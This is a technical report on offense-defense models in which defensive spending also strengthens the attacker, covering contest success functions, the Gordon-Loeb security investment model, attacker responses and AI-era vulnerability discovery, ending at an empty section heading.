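# Offense-defense models in which safety spending also helps the attacker

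## The basic model of attack and defense, and what it leaves out

Offense-defense models describe mathematically a contest between one party that wants to take or damage something and another that wants to protect it. Economists, political scientists and security researchers use them to work out how much protection is worth buying. Most of these models assume that protection hurts the attacker or, at worst, wastes the defender's money. But some protection also helps the attacker, which changes how much of it is worth buying.

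In a hypothetical case, a frontier town keeps its garrison a day's march from the pass that raiders use. The council builds a paved road that lets the soldiers reach the pass in three hours. But raiders who get past the soldiers can now reach the town in three hours too, and bring carts. The council has paid for a road that the raiders could never have built themselves. Whether the town is safer depends on how much the road helps each side and whether the raiders respond by coming in greater numbers.

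Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British army memo about a real project of this kind, a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memo, Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one, and the advantages would cancel out if both built. In the passage Jervis quotes, each line helps only the side that built it, whereas the town's road also helps the other side.

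Defensive spending, d, is what the defender invests to make attacks fail or do less harm. Attack effort, a, is what the attacker spends from its own resources. The leak is the part of defensive spending that helps the attacker. The leak rate, σ (sigma), is the number of units of attacking strength that one unit of defensive spending creates. If 30 units spent on the road are worth 15 units of extra effort to the raiders, σ is 0.5.

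### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. For Jervis, the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces that could attack. He asks separately whether, with the forces already in place, it is better to strike first or to wait.

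Most later writers also framed the question in terms of money. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1.

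Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this approach treats victory as something an attacker either secures by spending enough or does not get at all. Many attacks, such as an attempt to disrupt another country's infrastructure, can succeed partially or by chance. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore start from a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments. For a given level of success, the offense-defense balance is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that reaches that level. A larger number means an easier attack, and the number can change as both sides spend more. The function takes the two sides' investments as separate quantities, and a leak is a channel from the defender's investment to the attacker's.

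### From strength to a chance of success

A contest success function is a formula that turns both sides' strengths into the attacker's chance of success. The best known is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock used to study lobbying:

p = a / (a + θd)

Here p is the attacker's chance of success, and θ (theta) is the worth of a unit of defense compared with a unit of attack. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, give each side its own weight; θ is the defender's weight divided by the attacker's. Suppose the raiders spend 20 units, the town spends 30, and θ is 2. Then p = 20 / (20 + 2 × 30), or 25%. The raiders would have to spend twice as much as the town to have an even chance, however much the town spends.

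Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, uses a slightly more general version that raises each side's strength to a power m, which sets how decisive an advantage is. With the same numbers and m = 3, the raiders' chance drops from 25% to under 4%. As m grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100%.

Hirshleifer's complaint about the ratio form is that a side which invests nothing loses everything, however feeble its opponent. In real wars a country that surrenders often keeps something, because the victor finds it costly to locate and carry off all the spoils. His alternative is the difference form, in which only the gap between the strengths matters. With θ added to match the formula above, it reads:

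p = 1 / (1 + exp[k(θd − a)])

The expression exp[...] means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets, and k sets how sharply the odds respond to a gap in strength. If the raiders' strength is 20, the town's is 60 and k is 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's examples, then p is about 17%.

The two forms give different results when the scale of the conflict changes. If both sides double their spending, the ratio form still gives 25%, while the difference form falls to 4%. If instead each side gains 100 units of strength, the difference form stays at 17% and the ratio form rises to 43%.

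Which form to use depends on the conflict. Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to suit an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who tire. According to the survey by Jia and colleagues, under suitable assumptions about chance, the ratio form results when luck multiplies each side's effort and the difference form when luck adds to it. The choice of form also determines whether peace can last. Under the ratio form, if neither side is spending anything, the smallest effort raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so at least one side always arms. Under the difference form the gain is modest, and in Hirshleifer's example, with a prize worth 100 and k at 0.04, both sides do best to spend nothing.

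In both forms, a party's effort raises its own chance of winning and reduces its opponent's, as Jia and colleagues expect of any contest function. With a leak, some of the defender's effort counts on the attacker's side, so more defensive effort may no longer reduce the attacker's chance of winning.

The closest formal concept in recent work is the "headstart", the strength a contestant has before making any effort. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives from a few axioms a formula in which each contestant's strength is a constant b, the headstart, plus a term that grows with effort. A leak gives the attacker a headstart too, but the defender's spending determines its size. In the notation above, b = σd, and the attacker's strength becomes a + σd (this report's own working). With σ at 0.5, the raiders fight with 35 units instead of 20, and their chance under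 the ratio form rises from 25% to 35/95, or 37%. This assumes their own effort stays at 20, which may be wrong. Yu cites earlier findings that headstarts partly replace effort, so an attacker who receives a leak might spend less of its own money.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Contest functions describe two parties, but the standard model in the economics of computer security describes only one. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) ask how much a firm should pay to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Their model uses three numbers: the loss λ (lambda) from a breach, the probability t that someone attempts one, and the vulnerability v, which is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm adds no security. The expected loss without new spending is vL, where L = tλ.

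Spending d lowers the breach probability from v to S(d, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers S, that each dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and that S approaches zero without reaching it. The firm then picks the d that makes this as large as possible:

[v − S(d, v)]L − d

The net benefit of safety spending is the expected loss it prevents minus the amount spent. The firm should stop spending when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

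They solve the problem for two families of breach function, S = v/(αd + 1)^β and S = v^(αd + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. In both families the best spending is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and often much less. For the first family with β = 1, the best spending is (√(αvL) − 1)/α. With α = 0.00001, L = $400,000 and v = 1, the firm should spend $100,000, or 25% of its expected loss. At v = 0.5 it should spend $41,421, or 20.7%. The maximum share for this family is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25% for β = 1, 30% for β = 2, and approaches 1/e as β grows. In the second family, with the same α and L, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1. It should also spend nothing if v is above about 0.7, because very exposed information costs too much to protect.

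The 37% rule does not always hold. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructs breach functions that meet all the original conditions but justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one smoothness condition raises this to nearly 100%. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, credit the mathematicians Baryshnikov and Lelarge with finding a condition that guarantees the rule. Roughly, each extra dollar must cut the remaining risk by a percentage that never grows. The model remains in use. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) turns it into a four-step procedure for companies, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that come in bursts.

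Two of the model's assumptions, rather than its 37% result, limit its use here. Gordon and Loeb hold the threat probability t constant, so the attacker makes no decisions. They also assume that every extra dollar of spending lowers S. A small leak could still be represented in S as less productive spending, but a leak large enough to outweigh the benefit of the spending could not.

Willemson noticed part of this gap, remarking that the model omits how security spending can make attacks more expensive for the attacker. Spending can also encourage attacks. Suppose each extra $1,000 of visible security brings 1% more attempts, because thieves take it as a sign of something worth stealing. In the example with v = 0.5, the first $1,000 cuts the breach probability by about 1%, and the extra attempts cancel the whole gain (this report's calculation). A firm that trusted the original formula would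 still spend $41,421.

### Who moves first

Once the attacker makes decisions, the order of play matters. In simultaneous play, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. Modelers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. In sequential play, the defender typically moves first, and the attacker observes the defense before choosing its effort. Economists call this a Stackelberg game and solve it backwards, by first working out the attacker's best reply to each possible defense and then finding the defense that leaves the defender best off after that reply.

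The sequential version suits things anyone can see, such as a fort or a road, while the simultaneous version suits a secret patrol schedule. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, allow for both. Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009), in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, add a third game, in which the terrorist moves first, and find that the two sides sometimes prefer the same order of play.

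A defender who moves first can deter an attacker completely. Ebel and Mitra add an attacker to Gordon and Loeb's one-sided model of a firm. The attacker sees the firm's defenses and buys attempts at a fixed price for as long as they are profitable. If a breach is worth ten times the cost of one attempt, this attacker does not attack if each attempt has less than about a 9.5% chance of success. Ebel and Mitra also find that the firm should generally spend substantially more than the one-sided model recommends.

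A responsive attacker sees the defense and then chooses the effort that benefits it most. A fixed attacker's effort does not change when the defender spends more. The distinction matters for leaks because the aim is to measure net risk, which is the expected harm after counting the protection, the leak and, if the attacker is responsive, the attacker's response.

### Diminishing returns, displacement and leaks

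Defense can disappoint for three reasons that are easy to run together, since in each case somebody spends more and feels no safer.

In the ratio form, the town's spending has diminishing returns. With the raiders' effort at 20 and θ at 2, the first 10 units of spending cut the raiders' chance of success from 100% to 50%. The next 10 cut it to 33%, and the 10 after that to 25%. Each increase reduces the town's risk by less than the one before, but more spending never raises the risk or helps the raiders.

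Displacement happens when defending one target shifts attacks to another without making the attacker stronger. France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line before the Second World War but did not extend the line along the Belgian border, and Garfinkel and Dafoe note that Germany's successful war plan depended on that gap. The forts changed where the German army attacked but did not strengthen it. A defender responsible for both targets can spend heavily this way and barely change the total risk.

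We can test for a leak by asking whether the attacker ends up better placed than if the defender had burned the money. The town's spending on the road was a leak, because the raiders would otherwise have had no road. France's spending on fortresses was not, since the German army would have been just as strong if France had burned the money. A single measure can fail the town in all three ways at once, but this report covers only leaks. The other two failures matter here mainly because observers can mistake them for leaks.

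Defensive spending can leak to the attacker in several ways. It can add to the attacker's strength, as the road does, or as captured weapons do. It can make attacks cheaper, so that the same budget pays for more attempts. It can raise the value of the prize, as when a town moves all its silver into one strong vault. It can reveal information, since guards who stand at only one door show a thief which door matters. And it can bring the attacker recruits by angering people who had stayed out of the fight, an effect known as backlash.

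These routes enter the formulas in different places. Extra strength enters the contest function directly as σd. A richer prize is not a term in that function, but it increases the loss when an attack succeeds and gives the attacker a reason to mount a larger attack.

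## When more defense lowers risk if the attacker's effort is fixed

Extra strength is the easiest kind of leak to put into a formula. As before, total attacking strength is

A = a + σd

Holding the attacker's effort a constant separates the effect of the leak from the effect of the attacker's choices. Real raiders and hackers often adjust their effort, and the answers change when they do.

### The net-risk condition

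Let H(A, d) stand for expected harm. It rises with attacking strength and, at any given attacking strength, falls with defensive spending. One more unit of spending protects directly by −∂H/∂d, which is the fall in harm if attacking strength stayed put. It also creates σ units of attacking strength, each of which does harm ∂H/∂A. Total harm falls only if

−∂H/∂d > σ · ∂H/∂A

If the attacker's effort is fixed, more defense lowers risk when its direct protection exceeds the leak rate, σ, times the harm done by one more unit of attacking strength (this report's own working, as are the four worked cases that follow). Suppose one more unit of defense would prevent $4,000 of expected loss at the current attacking strength, and one more unit of attacking strength would add $10,000. Then the spending lowers risk as long as σ is below 0.4. To be worth buying, the unit of defense must reduce expected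 loss, after accounting for the leak, by at least its price.

The break-even figure of 0.4 is the amount of attacking strength that one unit of defense can just offset. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) uses nearly the reciprocal of this figure in a contest model where both sides invest in AI. Its "arms race ratio" R is the rise in breach probability from one more unit of offense divided by the fall from one more unit of defense, so spending lowers risk while σR is below 1. Bono finds that R grows with the defender's own investment, partly because the attacker's AI also erodes deployed defenses, and a larger defense leaves more to erode. At a given attacking strength, a heavily defended firm can therefore tolerate less of a leak than a lightly defended one.

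The condition is general, but it doesn't give an answer until somebody chooses a formula for H, and the choice matters a great deal.

### A single contest: ratio and difference forms

With the leak included, the ratio form becomes

p = (a + σd) / (a + σd + θd)

If a = 10, θ = 1 and σ = 0.25, the attacker's chance of success is 56% at d = 10 and 33% at d = 40. Without the leak, it would be 50% and 20%. More spending always lowers the risk, but never below σ/(σ + θ), which is 20% here.

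The attacker's strength divided by the defender's is a/(θd) + σ/θ. As defense spending d rises, the first term, which comes from the attacker's own effort, shrinks toward zero. The second term stays constant because the leak grows in proportion to the defense, so risk falls toward a floor above zero. The floor also depends on Hirshleifer's power m, because a higher m gives the stronger side a larger advantage. When the defender is four times as strong as the leak, raising m from 1 to 3 lowers the floor from 20% to 1.5%.

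In the ratio form, the net-risk condition reduces to a > 0, so defense spending lowers risk whenever the attacker makes some effort of its own, even if σ is larger than θ. With σ = 2 and θ = 1, every unit of defense gives the attacker twice what it gives the defender, yet the attacker's chance of success still falls from 100% toward 67% as spending grows. That result is hard to believe. It arises because a defender who has spent nothing is certain to lose, a feature Hirshleifer criticized, so any spending is an improvement.

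Most defenders already have some protection. If it has strength b and does not help the attacker, the attacker's odds after new spending d are (a + σd)/(b + θd). New spending then lowers risk only if σ/θ is smaller than a/b, the attacker's present odds. With a = 10, θ = 1 and σ = 0.25 as before, and b = 60, putting 40 units into a new program raises the attacker's chance of success from 14.3% to 16.7%. The same program would substantially lower the risk for a defender who started with no protection.

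The difference form gives a simpler result:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[k((θ − σ)d − a)])

The effect of spending on risk depends only on θ − σ. Each unit of spending lowers risk if θ exceeds σ and raises it if σ exceeds θ. In the first case, enough spending brings the risk as close to zero as the defender likes. In the earlier town example, where θ is 2, a leak rate of 0.5 raises the raiders' chance from 17% with no leak to 27%, still far below the 69% they would have if the town spent nothing. At a leak rate of 2.5, the same spending raises their chance from 69% to 80%.

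Under one standard contest function, a leak limits how safe the defender can get, while under another it determines whether the defender should spend at all. A defender who knows σ precisely can therefore still make the wrong decision by using the wrong contest function.

### Many separate attacks

Burglary and hacking look less like one battle than like a stream of attempts, some of which succeed. Expected harm is then the number of attempts times the chance that each gets through. Suppose each unit of spending stops a constant share of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the leak creates new attempts:

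H = (a + σd) · exp(−kd)

Suppose the attacker's fixed effort is a = 1 attempt, each unit of defense spending d adds σ = 0.5 attempts, and k = 0.2, so each unit also blocks about 18% of what was getting through. Harm starts at 1, peaks at about 1.37 when d = 3, and returns to 1 near d = 8.1, so spending less than that is worse than spending nothing. Harm then falls to 0.42 at d = 15 and 0.20 at d = 20.

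The hump appears because each unit of defense leaks enough to add a fixed number of attempts but stops only a percentage of them, which prevents little harm when there are few attacks. Harm rises at first whenever σ is greater than ka. If the defender had faced three attacks instead of one, ka would be 0.6, above the leak rate of 0.5, and harm would fall from the first unit of defense. The ratio form with existing walls gave a similar result, with a leak most dangerous to a defender who was already fairly safe.

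Protection can also level off. Some attacks may get through however much the defender spends, because the defense does not work on them. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* gives a likely example, old software in which defenders can find flaws but can't reliably patch them, and expects attackers to concentrate there. Suppose a fifth of attacks are of this kind:

H = (a + σd) · (0.2 + 0.8 exp(−0.5d))

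With a = 1 and a leak rate of only 0.05, harm drops quickly to a minimum of about 0.30 near d = 7.9. Beyond that point, more defense adds little protection but continues to help the attacker through the leak. Harm rises to 0.40 at d = 20, the same level as at about d = 3.5. At d = 80 it returns to 1, its level with no defense.

A program's early results are misleading in both cases. In the first, a defender who tried three units would see harm rise by more than a third and might cancel a program that would have worked at scale. In the second, three units would cut harm by more than half, and the defender might keep spending long after it should have stopped. With such curves, the right budget depends on what else the money could buy.

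### When both sides grow

A leak means that when the defender spends more, both sides get stronger. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not have leaks in mind, but they studied how an attacker's success changes when both sides' investments rise in step. They found that growth tends to favor the attacker when investments are low and the defender when they are high, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

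Neither contest function above can produce the pattern. If both sides' efforts grow in proportion, this changes nothing in the ratio form and always helps the stronger side in the difference form. The pattern requires many places to attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe include these in two models.

Their invasion model has a border with N points where an army might cross. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its D units evenly. The attacker chooses a few points and packs troops into each of them up to a maximum density M, beyond which soldiers get in each other's way. Breaking through at a point costs the attacker B times the number of defenders there, because defenders fight from cover. A common military rule of thumb sets B at 3. Whatever remains of the attacking force gets through, and the attacker's success S is the total across all points:

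S = sum over all points of max(0, Aᵢ − B · D/N)

Here Aᵢ is the attacking force at point i, and D/N cannot exceed M. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with N = 10, B = 2 and M = 1. If each side has 1 unit, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets 0.1 units of defenders, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With 2 units each, it attacks two points and gets 0.6 through at each, for a total of 1.2. With 4 each, it attacks four points, loses 0.8 at each and gets a total of only 0.8 through. With 5 each, every point holds 0.5 units of defenders. Beating them takes more than 1 unit, but only 1 unit fits at a point, so every attack fails once the defender has 5 or more units, however large the attacking army.

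The same pattern appears in a far more detailed combat model by Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Normandy landings as a historical example. Allied deception made the German army spread itself over many plausible beaches, while the Allies massed their troops on five. They suggest that if both sides had had much larger forces, Germany could have comfortably defended every plausible beach.

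Their software model replaces border points with vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an intruder in. The system contains N of them. Each side finds flaws at random, one per unit of effort, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker benefits only from a "zero-day", a flaw that it has found and the defender has not. The expected number is the attacker's finds times the share of flaws the defender missed:

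S = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

If there are ten flaws and each side spends one unit of effort, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days, since the two sides will probably find different flaws. If each side spends five units, the expected number rises to 2.5, the maximum. If each side spends ten, the defender finds every flaw and the attacker has no zero-days.

### How a leak imitates growth on both sides

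When only the defender increases its spending, an attacker with no effort of its own has strength σd, a constant fraction of the defender's. Both sides then grow in proportion, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, except that the defender pays for all of the growth. If the attacker does have some effort of its own, it starts out stronger than the defender, but the ratio of attack to defense falls toward σ as the defender spends more.

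The table, calculated for this report, compares the two situations in both models with N = 10. In the leak columns, the attacker's own effort stays at 1 and σ is 0.5.

| Defensive spending | Invasion: both sides spend this much | Invasion: only the defender spends, with a leak | Zero-days: both sides spend this much | Zero-days: only the defender spends, with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
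| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, the leak makes the attacker's success rise at first as defense increases, whereas without it each unit of defense would lower success from the start. In the software model, the defender has to find eight of the ten flaws before the attacker's success returns to its initial level. The initial rise occurs whenever σN is greater than a, so a bigger system makes it more likely. But the leak doesn't change the level of spending at which the attacker gets nothing, because extra attacking strength has no effect once the defender has covered every point.

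The model treats the leak as more of what the attacker already had. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes this kind of quantitative change, such as adding more battleships, from qualitative change, the arrival of a new form of force such as the first dreadnought. A leak that gives the attacker a new kind of weapon could change the contest function itself, in which case no value of σ would describe the leak well.

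The leak is a practical worry in vulnerability research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for detecting software flaws may also help malicious actors find and exploit them. But the table probably overstates the damage from a leaked tool, because it assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Two parties running the same scanner will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favors the defender. In the extreme case, the leak is harmless because the defender has already fixed every flaw it reveals to the attacker, but this would require the defender to fix flaws immediately.

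### Where the scaling result fails

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee their pattern. First, the attacker gains almost nothing at a fully covered point. Second, enough spending covers every point. Third, at some lower level of spending, the attacker can get well ahead of the defender at one or more points. Fourth, the attack as a whole achieves something if and only if at least one point gives way.

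The most fragile of these is that enough spending covers every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it holds for a warship defending itself with missiles. In the standard model, an attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors divided equally among them, each interceptor hits with probability P, and a missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the expected number of hits as

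S = Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

If the ratio of interceptors to missiles is fixed, expected hits grow in proportion to the number of missiles. With two interceptors per missile, P = 0.7 and Q = 0.5, ten missiles produce 0.45 expected hits and a hundred produce 4.5. Filling the sky with interceptors might stop every missile, but the interceptors would collide or destroy one another before they became that dense. Garfinkel and Dafoe think full coverage is more plausible for defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and engage several attackers one after another.

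A leak is especially bad here. If every interceptor the defender buys adds σ missiles to the attack, the defender can never have more than 1/σ interceptors per missile, so at σ = 0.25 the ratio stays below four to one. Hits fall at first as the ratio improves, then rise without limit as both sides add more interceptors and missiles (this report's own working).

Software may not allow full coverage either. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that real systems rarely stay the same. Companies add features, suppliers change the underlying code and new employees arrive, and each change can give attackers a new way in. Even security fixes can introduce flaws, so they can also help the attacker slightly.

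Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that a defender eventually covers every possible attack if the list of attacks is finite. They assume that each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given open attack, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. With N possible attacks, full coverage then takes at most N/ε rounds on average. They also give a formula for how many rounds are enough to reach a chosen level of confidence. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each per round, 231 rounds give at least a 99% chance of full coverage. If the list grows forever, the defender still gets to each particular attack eventually, but at every moment at least one attack remains open, which is enough for a persistent attacker.

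Defense at each system can also weaken as the number of systems grows. In Bono's model, its effectiveness can shrink toward zero if warnings about an attack on one system do not help protect the others. If the warnings carry over fully, the number of systems makes no difference.

Some defenders never reach the high end of the curve. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Such firms rely on being too unprofitable to attack. Better tools for everyone would mostly bring them more attackers, because these firms would not use the tools themselves.

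Garfinkel and Dafoe's models also have only one round, in which both sides use everything they have. They guess that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) suggests otherwise. It treats flaws as jobs in a queue. The defender has to discover each flaw and then patch it, and meanwhile attackers gather around it and attract others. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the rate at which it works through the patching queue.

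In the baseline example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, compared with rates of 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for patching, and a flaw suffers 34 exploits on average. When both sides double their AI capability, the patching rate rises to 1.20 and the discovery rate to 0.50, but the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55. Discovery is now the bottleneck because it is slower than the attackers' growth. The average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite, because a few flaws stay open long enough to draw enormous numbers of attackers.

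Scaling both sides by other amounts in their formula shows that growth favors the defender first and the attacker later, the opposite of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern (this report's own calculation). A 20% increase cuts the average from 34 exploits to about 18, but any increase beyond about 67% makes the average unbounded. This result depends on two assumptions, that the crowd keeps growing for as long as a flaw is open and that attackers leave at the same rate however good their AI is. Because the leaving rate is fixed, doubling attackers' capability more than triples their net growth. In the version by Cosandal and colleagues where attackers lose interest over time, the average stays finite.

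Slow patching also causes trouble in less extreme ways. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects AI bug-finding to favor defense in the long run, with a rough transition in 2026 and 2027 because patches reach users slowly. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this delay in a game of 48 weekly rounds, with one action per side in each round. The defender must detect a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and build an exploit. It can also study a shipped patch to learn what the patch fixes, then attack users who haven't installed it. This route depends on the defender shipping a patch, so it is a clear example of a leak. With two flaws and slow installation, the route's share peaks at 54%.

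Landolt and colleagues then give both sides the same AI model. As that model advances from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. A panel of AI-simulated experts estimated the success rates behind these figures, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact values. When only the defender has the newest model and the attacker stays one generation behind, the frequency drops to 0.26 and welfare improves to −9.47. The defender's model is the same as when both sides have the newest one, so the improvement comes from the attacker having an older model.

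## When the attacker adjusts its effort to the defense

An attacker facing a stronger defense can give up, keep its effort the same or increase it. Models with a fixed attacker assume that its effort stays the same. Zhuang and Bier dropped this assumption to work out how a government should divide its spending between protection against terrorism and protection against natural disasters. A terrorist group may change its plans when it sees a new barrier, whereas a sea wall has no effect on the hurricane itself.

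In the single-target model, the attacker chooses the effort that maximizes the value of a successful attack times its probability, minus the cost of the effort. Attack and defense both have diminishing returns. An attacker who makes no effort does no damage, and enough defense brings the chance of damage as close to zero as the defender wants. Each side knows the other's values and costs. Neither has a fixed budget, although a cost that rises steeply enough has the same effect. At any given level of attack effort, more defense always lowers the risk, so the model excludes any direct help that defense might give the attacker and isolates the effect of the attacker's response.

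### How effort responds to defense

The attacker adds effort until the next unit would cost more than it brings in. New defense makes the attack less likely to succeed, but it can raise or lower the value of that next unit. If it raises the value, the attacker works harder to make up for lost ground. If it lowers the value, the attacker cuts back because attacking pays less. Zhuang and Bier illustrate both responses with a version of the ratio form:

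p = a / [10(a + d + b)]

The target's security before any spending is b, and the 10 limits the attacker's chance of success to 10%. Suppose b is 1, a unit of effort costs 1 and a successful attack is worth 500 to the attacker. By the paper's formula, the attacker spends about 6.1 on an undefended target and succeeds 8.6% of the time. As defensive spending, d, rises to 11.5, attack effort roughly doubles to 12.5. It then declines, and the attacker gives up when d reaches 49.

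The defender is still better off at d = 11.5, because the attacker's chance of success has fallen to 5%. But if effort had stayed at 6.1, the chance would have been 3.3%. Zhuang and Bier divide the effect of defense into a direct reduction in risk and an indirect change through the attacker's effort. A defender who ignores the indirect part will overestimate how much the spending reduces risk whenever the attacker responds by working harder, and will underestimate it for less valuable targets. With the same b, every unit of defense reduces the attacker's effort if success is worth between 10 and 40, and nobody attacks if it is worth less than 10.

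The attacker's effort peaks when its chance of success is half the maximum. In the plain ratio form, the maximum is 100%, so an attacker who is ahead responds to more defense with more effort, and one who is behind responds with less. In a related result, Dixit (1987) found in *Strategic Behavior in Contests* that when two sides are unequal, a favorite who can commit first spends more than it would in simultaneous play, and an underdog who can commit first spends less.

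Suppose a town and its raiders are equally effective per unit of effort, and the raiders value the town's goods at 100. If the town stands to lose 150, it should spend 36 when both sides choose their effort at the same time, but about 56 when it moves first, because the extra spending discourages the raiders. If it stands to lose only 60, it should spend about 14 when both choose at the same time, but only 9 when it moves first, because a smaller defense provokes less effort from raiders who are likely to win anyway (this report's own calculations).

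People partly behave this way in the laboratory. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favorites who moved first overcommitted, and that underdogs often chose the best response to the favorite's move. This somewhat supports treating attackers as responsive, although laboratory subjects playing for a prize differ greatly from terrorists.

Zhuang and Bier also prove that, if the attacker has only one best reply, the defender does at least as well by moving first as by moving simultaneously, because it can always commit to the amount it would have chosen in simultaneous play and may find a better one. They therefore advise defenders in general to advertise their investments. In their simultaneous game, a defender can never completely deter an attacker who is interested in the target, because a defender that expected no attack would spend nothing on protection, and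 the attacker would then have a reason to attack. A defender that commits first can deter the attacker completely. With a prize of 25 in the example above, 1.5 units of visible spending are enough to do so.

Zhuang and Bier offer these results as qualitative guidance, since the numbers a real defender would need are hard to estimate.

### Repeated attempts and the price of deterrence

A computer intruder can usually try again after failing. Ebel and Mitra model this with y independent attempts, each of which succeeds with probability s, the system's vulnerability. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

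1 − (1 − s)^y

The attacker chooses y to maximize G times this probability, minus cy, where G is the prize and c is the cost of one attempt. The model is adapted from one that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used around 1951 to study weapons deployment.

Suppose the prize is 10 and each attempt costs 1. At a vulnerability of 0.75, the attacker does best with about 1.9 attempts (the model allows fractions). If the defender cuts the vulnerability to 0.24, the best number rises to about 3.7, but the breach probability still falls from about 0.93 to 0.63. It would have fallen to 0.40 if the attacker had stayed at 1.9 attempts, so the extra attempts cancel more than two-fifths of the reduction. The attacker's best number of attempts peaks at 3.7, which is 1/e, or about 37%, of the ten attempts the prize could pay for. Ebel and Mitra show that this share is the same for every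 prize and cost.

Two statements in their 2022 paper seem to conflict. Their equation for the breach probability after the attacker's best response shows that this probability always falls as vulnerability falls. But they later remark that the defender's expected loss may rise with the defender's effort over some range, because a less vulnerable system may entice the attacker to try harder. This can't happen in their model if expected loss means the damage from a breach times its probability. However, the total that their defender minimizes also includes the money spent on defense, and that total can rise.

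One of their examples has a potential loss of $100,000, an equal prize for the attacker and a cost of $10,000 per attempt. Vulnerability follows Gordon and Loeb's second formula, with α at 0.0001. If it starts at 0.9, the expected damage without new spending is about $95,700. Spending $55,800 lowers the vulnerability to 0.5 and the expected damage to $85,600, but raises the total cost to $141,400 (calculated here from their formulas). The attacker's response makes the spending a net loss without making a breach more likely. The 2023 workshop version, *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, omits the remark and includes a graph in which total cost both rises and falls.

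The threshold of about 9.5% that deters an attacker whose prize is worth ten attempts comes from a general formula. Even the first attempt isn't worth its cost once vulnerability falls to

1 − exp(−c/G)

For a large prize, this is roughly c/G. For example, if a breach is worth 100 times the cost of an attempt, each attempt must have about a 1% chance of success or less to deter the attacker. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the "Price of Deterrence".

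Whether the defender should pay to deter all attacks depends on how vulnerable the system is at the start. In the $100,000 example, a defender with a starting vulnerability of 0.5 can deter all attacks for about $23,900. At 0.9, deterrence would cost about $213,000, more than the defender could lose, so it should spend nothing. The best policy switches from full deterrence to no spending at a starting vulnerability of about 0.8. Just below that point, the defender should spend about $94,000, far above Gordon and Loeb's limit of 37% of the expected loss. With other breach functions, an intermediate amount is sometimes best.

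### Attackers who quit and attackers who change methods

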